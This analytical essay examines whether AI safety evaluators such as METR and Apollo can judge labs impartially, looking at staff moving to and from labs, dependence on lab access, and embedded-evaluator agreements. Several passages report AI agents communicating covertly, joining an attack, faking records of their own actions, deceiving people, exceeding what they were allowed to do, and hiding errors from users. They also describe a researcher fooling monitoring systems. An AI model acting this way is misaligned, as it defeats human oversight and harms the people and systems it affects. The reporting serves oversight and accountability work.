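METR also offers high pay. Its *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs. *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*, an advertisement for someone to run evaluations, lists a range of $286,000 to $503,000 a year. *Member of Technical Staff, Research* lists $250,000 to $450,000, with the possibility of much more for exceptional researchers.

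If METR had 50 employees and paid each $503,000, salaries would cost about $25 million a year. The $71 million would cover almost three years of that, leaving aside computing and other costs. So METR can probably match the base salary a lab would offer most people who might leave, but it can't match the lab's shares or offer them a frontier model to train.

More funding also doesn't quickly increase the number of experienced researchers. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations were short of senior people who could supervise junior ones. An evaluator that loses a senior researcher may have to stop hiring juniors for a while.

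Showing that departures to labs were doing serious damage would require evidence that they led to delayed reports, abandoned projects or refused requests for testing, not just a count of resignations. METR still published its study of task length after Ziegler had left for Anthropic. It also gains people from labs, such as Benton and Engels in August 2026, so departures may be less of a problem for it than the rapid growth in demand for testing.

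METR itself faces the complaint that it takes people from other safety work. In an online argument about this, Barnes wrote that only two or three of METR's current employees had worked full-time in technical AI safety before they joined. She said she kept track of this because she didn't want to pull people from other good work.

Another participant looked through the staff list and recognised about half the names. He listed 14 people, including Barnes, and said they had been around AI safety for years and would probably be working on something related if METR didn't exist. Barnes conceded that her figure was overstated but disputed many of his examples. One person had come straight from an undergraduate degree, another had left a PhD in theoretical computer science, and several had worked in grantmaking or policy.

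For comparison, she listed from memory 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience in technical safety work, and guessed that she was wrong about two of them. By her count, 21 had been on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and the other nine came from universities or nonprofits. If that is roughly right, most of Anthropic's experienced safety staff came from other labs. The 21 include Saunders and Ziegler, who had also worked at METR, so the list understates how many had worked at an evaluator.

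The two sides were partly counting different people. Barnes meant technical researchers with full-time jobs in the field. Her critics thought people who can manage, start organisations or explain AI risk to the public were scarcer and more valuable, and METR employs several such people. Barnes replied that she didn't think technical talent was vastly more important either. She had assumed people would expect METR to use up technical talent, since most of its jobs are technical.

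Barnes has the better argument about technical staff. METR is too small to have taken most of the field's technical people, and one of her critics agreed that it had done no significant harm in this area, while Anthropic had done a great deal of harm. It's harder to judge whether METR's managers and writers would have done more good elsewhere, because nobody knows what they would have done instead.

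### What the labs gain

A lab that hires an evaluator gets someone who knows what good testing looks like and has seen tests fail because a model detected the test or the people running it gave up too early. The evaluator may also know what an outside reader will find unconvincing in a safety report. People who have only worked inside the lab can learn these things too, but they may learn them only after publishing a bad report.

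An evaluator who joins a lab's safety team may be able to improve models at a stage when outsiders rarely have access to them. Outside evaluators often see a model shortly before its release, after the lab has spent the money to develop it and announced a release date. A member of the safety team can raise an objection months earlier, while the lab can still change how it trains the model.

Outsiders may also trust her more than they trust the lab. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary published in thezvi in October 2026, includes praise from several people outside OpenAI for Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang. One of these outsiders credits the three with a central part in the METR and Redwood investigation and in efforts to agree on a shared standard across labs for keeping models' reasoning readable. She also thinks they pushed OpenAI to do better while defending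 it against criticism they considered unfair.

People tend to be generous to colleagues who have just lost their jobs, so this praise probably overstates what the three achieved. But it suggests why a lab might want former evaluators. When someone with a record of criticising models says a particular criticism is wrong, other researchers have a reason to listen.

That trust, like trust in other well-known recruits, can also make a lab look safer than it is. A respected tester may not have worked on the lab's newest model, or may have been overruled about it. Her reputation is a good guide to the lab's safety only if she has some influence over its decisions and can publicly disagree with them.

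## Can former lab employees assess labs impartially?

Beth Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before she founded METR. One critic, who thinks evaluations do more harm than good, sees careers like hers as part of the reason evaluators can't claim to be independent. He advises ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. His best argument, which has little to do with anyone's career, is that evaluators can do most of their work only if the labs give them access.

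### The argument and the replies

One critic complains that the people who check the labs and the people who run them belong to the same circle. Both people METR listed as leaders had come from OpenAI, as had a couple of Apollo's staff and Paul Christiano, who became head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The critic accepts that an evaluator can benefit from a few senior people with industry experience, but he objects to the overall pattern, especially in organisations that advertise their independence.

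He also argues that the labs hold all the power. They decide whether and when an evaluator gets access to a model and what it must keep secret, which is why the insiders he has spoken to won't oppose them publicly. Yet METR and Apollo present the labs as partners, and he thinks evaluators treat the number of labs that work with them as a sign of success. He adds that evaluators test models for free while donors and taxpayers pay, which is true of METR but not generally of Apollo.

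The insiders are anonymous, and he doesn't say how many there were or where they worked. He also has a stake in the argument, since he urges people who fund or work for evaluators to consider ControlAI instead.

Several readers disagreed with the critic about careers. One pointed out that people also move between Wall Street and its regulators, because few others understand finance well enough, and that expertise in AI is just as rare. This reader thought it fairer to criticise particular decisions evaluators had made, or failed to make, than to infer misconduct from who used to work with whom, but he called the fear of losing access a much better criticism. Another thought old personal connections were such weak evidence that relying on them suggested the critic had nothing stronger.

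The critic replied that he had criticised both conduct and connections. He looked at connections for the same reason he had counted friendships, which was that outsiders see too little of the conduct. People lie or withhold information, he argued, and even honest organisations take time to document what they do and check it for publication. He said connections are a less accurate guide than conduct, but easier to find and harder to fake.

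A director's past job at a lab is evidence that an evaluator is biased, but how strong that evidence is depends on how many impartial evaluators also hire their directors from labs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that former lab employees run 95% of biased evaluators and also 80% of impartial ones, because labs are where people learn the work. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that an evaluator is biased should raise that to only 34% on learning that its director came from OpenAI. If former lab employees ran just 20% of impartial evaluators, the figure would rise to 67%.

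The true share of former lab employees at evaluators is unknown, but an evaluator can clearly find leaders outside the labs. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, came to Apollo from a university. One reader who sided with the critic wanted at least a few competent evaluators from entirely outside the labs' social circle. That seems a good idea even if the existing evaluators are honest.

It's also unclear which way a past job would bias someone. A former OpenAI employee might give her old colleagues the benefit of the doubt, or she might have left because she distrusted them. Joe Benton publicly criticised Anthropic after he moved from its safety team to METR, so Anthropic has more reason than the public to worry about how he would assess it. If Barnes still felt loyal to OpenAI, she might be too hard on Anthropic, its main rival. The need for access, by contrast, nearly always gives an evaluator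 a reason to be gentle.

### How much METR needs the labs

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluations of particular models since 2023. METR did 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including every one that covered an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese models that anyone can download. METR can test any model without permission after its release, but testing then is too late to warn anyone before the release, and METR learns nothing about the models a lab uses only internally.

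METR had almost no power over the labs in its first tests, of GPT-4 and Claude, which is partly why it says the tests weren't audits. It had no right to share its findings outside the labs, and the labs had made no formal commitment to consider the results when deciding whether to release the models.

By late 2025 METR was choosing some of its own projects. METR (2025) named risk assessment as one of its three main lines of work and asked donors to fund it. This led to the Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its summary for donors, METR doesn't say whether any other company refused to take part, what the four could withhold, or whether one of them could have withdrawn without the public knowing.

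METR depends on Anthropic for both the subject and the evidence when it reviews the company's risk reports. Anthropic writes a report arguing that its models pose little risk and gives METR a fuller version than it publishes. METR then judges the argument. In the first of these reviews, METR (2025) found that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. Both the report and the review went through several revisions during the process.

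A year later, Anthropic still had the right to veto a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes or redact any part of it, as they disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The company did neither. The reviewers made small changes in response to its comments, mostly to wording and clarity, and kept all their conclusions. This is reassuring about the published review, but readers can't know whether the veto made the three write more cautiously.

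They had agreed to these terms before October 2026, when Anthropic gave a METR team access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks under the new arrangement, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

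### The inquiry at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the report on the attack on Hugging Face, gives the clearest account of what dependence on a lab involves. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. As usual, METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

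OpenAI chose the dates that the inquiry would cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI asked for one of them, about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That was a fair question, since the agents were trying to break into software and many of their tasks turned out to be impossible. But the agreement left out three topics from METR's own earlier plan for such inquiries:

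- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose during training, and how to correct it

It also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its plans to fix the problem. These topics could have embarrassed OpenAI more than the ones it accepted, and a lab that can exclude such topics has less need to influence what assessors conclude.

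OpenAI also controlled the evidence. The investigators planned to stay for two days and started with about 285 transcripts of agents' work that OpenAI had selected. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a second, overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts. METR says these visits substantially deepened its understanding and led it to expand and revise the report. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitations, without which METR would have had to publish a weaker report.

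Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) long, far too much for the three investigators to read, so they relied on copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of Sol. METR warns that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and that it might have lied without anyone noticing. An investigator who had never worked at a lab would have faced the same problem.

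Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR could tell readers if OpenAI had removed anything important. METR also made changes to structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

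In a footnote, METR admits that its work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". The investigators knew that their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its main claims and conclusions.

This is much better evidence than the critic's anonymous insiders, because METR is describing its own conduct and gains nothing by admitting it. It supports a milder version of his claim. METR says that the wish to be invited again influenced how it wrote the report, but not that OpenAI threatened to cut off its access or that METR dropped a finding. METR's reasons were partly public-spirited, since the public would learn less if labs stopped inviting anyone, and they would apply equally to an investigator who had spent her whole career at a university.

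One reader blamed OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates air accidents, and the law to require it if labs wouldn't agree.

### What METR published anyway

METR has published findings that would be hard to explain if it were simply protecting the labs. It reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined anyway. At least 20% of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% successfully faked some entries.

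The Frontier Risk Report contained unwelcome findings for four companies. METR concluded that AI agents inside the labs plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do. The METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems disabled or fooled them with modest effort. Other findings were more comforting. The agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, and Anthropic's monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading his or her notes.

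METR has also criticised Anthropic's reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) found several weaknesses in the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of the model causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and too few answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic planned to correct its report, so METR wrote a second version of its review, but told readers to rely on the first version.

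METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report, but that its own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a key field had persuaded it. Sceptics who might think this was convenient for Anthropic could check at least some of the reasons METR gave.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also showed that Anthropic had been less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public report as saying that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put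 the best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would have had good reason to leave this out. Anthropic could have redacted the non-public figures but did not.

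These findings show that METR can publish bad news about labs it depends on, but not how much it left out or toned down, since nobody outside has seen its drafts. They are also weak evidence about other evaluators, which may have less money or less public attention to protect them. A small evaluator that relied on one lab for most of its work would take a bigger risk by criticising that lab.

### When readers can't check the evidence

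The impartiality of evaluators matters most when the public can't check their claims. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

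thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff disagreed among themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and the redactions limited how precisely they could explain their estimates. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would find this result unwelcome, because it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month and some investors would be pleased that its rate of progress had doubled.

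Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had "redacted a lot" and accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his defence that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers who can't see all the evidence have to decide whether to trust METR, which makes its staff's careers and its need for access relevant. If METR had published all the evidence, a biased interpretation would matter less because other researchers could correct it.

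Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, has argued in a personal capacity against relying on the private judgment of people like herself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against agreed standards, but an evaluator looking at ambiguous evidence about AI has to use personal judgment, which leaves more room for bias. Cotra thinks the field can't develop proper standards while the evidence stays hidden.

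Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to be financially independent, apart from the free credits. It's harder to see how any evaluator could be fully independent operationally while the lab decides what the evaluator can see.

### How to tell the two effects apart

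If METR were too lenient with OpenAI, researchers couldn't tell from its staff list alone whether old loyalties or the need for access was the cause. They would need to compare evaluators who assess the same model and differ in only one of these ways.

Suppose a lab secretly trains 20 serious flaws into a model and gives it to four teams. Two teams consist of former lab employees and two of people who have never worked at a lab. In each pair, one team needs the lab's permission for its next project and the other doesn't. The researchers record how many flaws each team finds and how many it publishes. These results are invented:

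| Team | Flaws found | Flaws published | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former lab staff who need access | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Former lab staff who don't need access | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| Outsiders who need access | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| Outsiders who don't need access | 14 | 13 | 93% |

Here, evaluators withhold findings almost entirely because they need access. Former lab staff are about as candid as outsiders with the same need for access, and they find more flaws, so a rule against hiring them would make the evaluations worse. The critic would be right to worry about careers if former lab staff had published about 65% of their findings whether or not they needed access, while outsiders published over 90%.

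A study of impartiality should count the flaws each team finds as well as those it publishes. Otherwise a team that missed a problem would look the same as one that kept quiet about it, and an honest team with little experience might appear biased. The researchers could also hide from evaluators which lab made the model, to see whether former OpenAI employees treat OpenAI differently from its rivals.

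A real experiment would be awkward to run. Evaluators would take more care to be impartial if they knew they were being tested, so they would have to agree in advance that one of their assignments might be a disguised test. Few teams would fit neatly into one of the table's categories, and people who choose to work at labs may differ from others for reasons other than having worked there. With only four teams, one unusually blunt person could also change the result.

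Existing evaluations don't show whether former lab employees assess labs differently from other evaluators. METR and Apollo have both tested OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, but METR mainly measures what models can do, while Apollo looks for deception. If their conclusions differ, it is more likely because they test for different things than because their leaders had different careers.

A law that guaranteed access would allow a better test, because the same people could assess the same labs before and after it took effect. Their past jobs would be the same both times, so if they became noticeably harsher, their earlier leniency probably came from needing permission. Researchers would still have to account for changes in the models.

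The easiest option is to compare drafts. METR gave OpenAI a private report before publishing a public one, and it reviewed two versions of some of Anthropic's reports. A trusted outsider could read all the drafts, with the labs' comments, and mark each criticism that disappeared or became milder. She would also need to know who asked for each change and whether new evidence justified it. This would miss criticisms that the evaluators never wrote down, but it would show what the judgment calls in METR's footnote changed.

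## What changes when evaluators work inside the labs?

Six METR employees now have desks and company laptops at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. They still work for METR, so a list of job changes would omit them, even though they may now spend more time with Anthropic's staff than with METR's.

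Evaluators first tried shorter visits on stricter terms. In the three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026, the METR and Redwood researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose any removals.

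### What tests of a finished model miss

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. Apollo Research thinks evaluators need to start much sooner. Its reasoning, as reported in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, is that testers who come in shortly before a launch can't see misbehaviour that appears during training or watch how the lab's own staff use a model before the public gets it. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release.

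UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. An evaluator who tested only the finished model might find it honest, but couldn't tell whether training had removed the habit or taught the model to hide it better. With access to checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training), the evaluator could find out when the habit appeared and what OpenAI was rewarding at the time.

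Models can also behave differently when they know someone is testing them, as Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier joint research. Records of ordinary work inside the lab help evaluators check for this. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, has pointed out that outsiders also need records of the training data to tell whether a lab trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. If it did, a good score would be poor evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

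TecnoAndroid also reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think outside observers could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That is harder to believe, because OpenAI's own safety staff were already there, with at least as much access as an outsider would have had, and they didn't prevent it. Embedded evaluators seem more likely to help by finding out what happened and telling the public.

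### What Amodei and Altman promised

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes him as committing to "employee-like access".

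OpenAI was more cautious when it went into detail. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the company said that assessors should have "editorial independence" and control their findings. But it also wanted labs to agree on scope and access with assessors beforehand, and to be able to protect sensitive information. Its later agreements fit this description fairly well, but fit Altman's promise much less well.

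Two people familiar with the private talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the description wasn't accurate for all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

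### The two arrangements

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | METR; SecureBio; Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Apollo; METR; Transluce; Goodfire |
| Number of people | METR: six. Others: unclear | Apollo: six. Others: unclear |
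| Scope | METR: risks, incidents and company practices. SecureBio: one chapter of a risk report. Faculty: attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | Apollo: whether models secretly resist control. METR: one large training run, and monitoring. Transluce: OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire: the inner workings of models during training |
| Duration | Unclear | Apollo: four months. Others: unclear |
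| Payment | METR: none. Accenture: Anthropic pays. SecureBio: unclear | METR: none for risk assessments. Others: unclear |
| Right to publish | METR: yes, without a veto. SecureBio: only with approval. Faculty: probably only with approval at first | Apollo: two reports with its own conclusions. Goodfire: some findings. METR and Transluce: unclear |
| What the lab can withhold | From METR: customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. It can also redact narrow categories from METR's reports | From Apollo: information that is technically hard to provide, risky for security or commercially secret. It can also redact confidential evidence from Apollo's reports |
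| Main accounts | NDTV, Clubic | thezvi, ITPro, UA.News, Mother Jones |

Anthropic's terms for METR include most of what Amodei promised. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. The company withholds the design of its models because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share details when they are necessary for an assessment.

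Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has the lowest. At that level, Anthropic decides what an evaluator sees and has to approve what it publishes. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic says newcomers start with fewer rights until they have shown that they can keep secrets and do the work. That is a reasonable precaution, but it gives a new evaluator a reason to avoid annoying the company until it has moved up.

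Six people may also be too few. Anthropic compares its scheme to the bank examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because regulators send whole teams of examiners to banks and rotate them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that METR's team will spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

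Apollo has the same number of people for a much narrower job. It will examine four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Demanding tests do not get the models to attempt it.
- The models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

Six people working for four months provide 24 person-months of work, or six per claim. That could be enough for a careful answer about the models OpenAI shows them, but not about the company as a whole.

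### Accenture's business with Anthropic

In September, Anthropic named Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, which Accenture bought this year, leads the work. Anthropic pays for it directly, saying the work was too important and urgent to wait, according to CNBC. In the long term, Anthropic wants governments or a pooled fund to pay for embedded evaluation.

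Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. An open letter from a group of evaluators opposes embedding firms that have significant other business with the lab.

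Accenture is much larger than METR, so it could more easily survive losing an evaluation contract. But it has more to lose if a critical report damages its whole relationship with Anthropic, and Faculty's researchers would know that. Their tests may still help Anthropic fix its models, but the public should give a reassuring report from Faculty less weight than one from METR.

### How OpenAI's terms compare with Altman's pledge

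Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, welcomed OpenAI's agreements and approved of all four assessors, but argued that the terms don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement from late September that leaves open how independent evaluations should work. OpenAI didn't mention Altman's commitment. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that the company was retreating to a weaker promise, though he hoped it would use the pilot as a step towards the stronger one.

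An ordinary employee can ask a colleague a question without the kind of permission that outside assessors need. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, and in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

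Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, a second-hand account of an NPR report, adds that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the same account, a spokesperson for the company responds that the industry has no established standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time.

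METR's role at OpenAI is narrower than its role at Anthropic. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI chose the run and concedes that the assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. When OpenAI announced the work, it wrote that it "intended" to conduct two assessments with METR and had only preliminarily agreed to one of them, a new test of its monitoring.

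OpenAI's terms are better on publication. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo's reports just because the finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its case. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that his team ignored a warning in August. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example by finding the warning in the records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but perhaps not what it was.

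Apollo itself wants employee-level access and calls the pilot an ambitious first step, according to El Observador's *OpenAI suma evaluadores externos de seguridad*.

Goodfire's work looks least like an independent assessment. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and their main readers will be OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A purchase would have moved an assessor's entire staff into the lab at once.

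### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while evaluators were still negotiating with OpenAI, the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety or alignment: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak, who had come to OpenAI from evaluators, had helped with the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

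Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then walked him out. By his account, the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He pointed out that "talking to METR was my job". According to CNBC, he and Balesni believe they lost their jobs because of how they dealt with outside evaluators. But in his own post, which The Indian Express prints, Korbak wrote that this was the reason OpenAI gave him, and that he believed the real one was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

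Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, denied it, and invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. Wang, by contrast, wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), she said she had once needed the inbox for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

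OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for speaking out. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. They said the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described. They added that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and has many researchers who work productively with outside safety groups. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem wasn't limited to their work with an outside evaluator.

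OpenAI gave no specifics, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. That isn't evidence of guilt. Even Mowshowitz, who is sceptical of the company's explanation, accepts that it could have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying so little. Korbak had written publicly that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so. OpenAI evidently tolerated some open criticism from him, though it may later have stopped doing so.

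Outsiders still don't know what information the three allegedly mishandled, who received it, or whether anyone had authorised them to share it. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the allegation involved sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. METR declined to comment to NPR. It's also unclear whether Wang read any of the executive's email after she no longer needed it, and whether OpenAI has treated similar conduct by other employees more leniently.

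The two accounts could both be partly true. For example, Korbak might have answered a question from METR without the approval a policy required, because answering METR's questions was his job and he thought the policy didn't apply. OpenAI could honestly call that a violation while he honestly said he had done what the company asked. This is a guess, but clearer rules would help in such a case. In an open letter, the three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, keep its promise to embed assessors, and preserve its ability to monitor models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations.

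All three worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI still included METR among the four assessors it announced in November.

The effect on other employees may last longer. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute, so his account may be one-sided. But even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals, its staff can't tell from the public explanation which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Embedded assessors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment, which leaves less room for misunderstanding about what they can share.

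### What daily contact does to judgment

An evaluator who works inside a lab gets better evidence. She can ask the engineer who wrote a monitoring system why it ignores certain actions, then check his answer in the code that afternoon. An outside evaluator might need two weeks of emails to get the same answer, and might never learn that the system ignores those actions.

She also gets to know the engineer. Suppose she finds a gap in his system on Friday, and he apologises and fixes it by Monday. She may decide that the gap is no longer worth including in her report, even though nobody has told her to leave it out and the lab hasn't redacted anything. The lab is safer because of her, but the public doesn't learn that the gap existed or how long it had been there.

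Anthropic's confidentiality rules could make this worse. The six METR employees can discuss what they see with Anthropic's staff, but other METR researchers have no access to the team's work, even if they are working with Anthropic on something else. If Anthropic's engineers insist that a problem is minor, the six can't easily get a second opinion from a METR colleague who has no friends at the company. The rules protect real secrets, and Anthropic might not have offered so much access without them. But they also cut the team off from the people best placed to notice if its judgment drifts.

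Apollo had worked closely with OpenAI before it began evaluating the company from the inside. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the two organisations built tests for scheming and tried to reduce it by training o3 to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The share of tests in which o3 withheld or distorted relevant information fell from 13% to 0.4%. Apollo must now judge whether OpenAI's training and tests are good enough. If OpenAI still relies on their joint methods, Apollo will partly be assessing its own work. Few other organisations know as much about scheming, so excluding Apollo to avoid this conflict would mean losing expertise that is hard to replace. Apollo could instead ask staff who had no part in the earlier project to review those methods.

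No one seems to have measured whether working inside a lab makes evaluators more lenient. The three-week visits to Anthropic and OpenAI both exposed weaknesses in the labs' monitoring, so evaluators can work alongside lab staff and still be useful critics. But both visits were short, and the visitors' job was to find weaknesses. Sympathy is more likely to affect an evaluator's judgment after several months, when she has to decide whether people she likes have taken an unreasonable risk.

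### Who can hire embedded staff

Embedding also works as a long job interview. After four months, OpenAI's managers will know how Apollo's six people think, how quickly they work and whether they are pleasant to work with. The six will know which OpenAI teams they would like to join. Apollo could lose a sixth of its team to one job offer. As with credit-rating analysts, the conflict of interest would begin before anyone moved, because an evaluator who hopes for an offer from OpenAI still has to finish her report.

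Lab employees can also leave for evaluators. Someone who spends months helping METR find records may find she prefers its work to her own. She would also have seen whether METR changes anything at the lab, which is hard to judge from its published reports. Evaluators could gain a good deal from this contact, but the labs' equity will probably draw more people from evaluators to labs.

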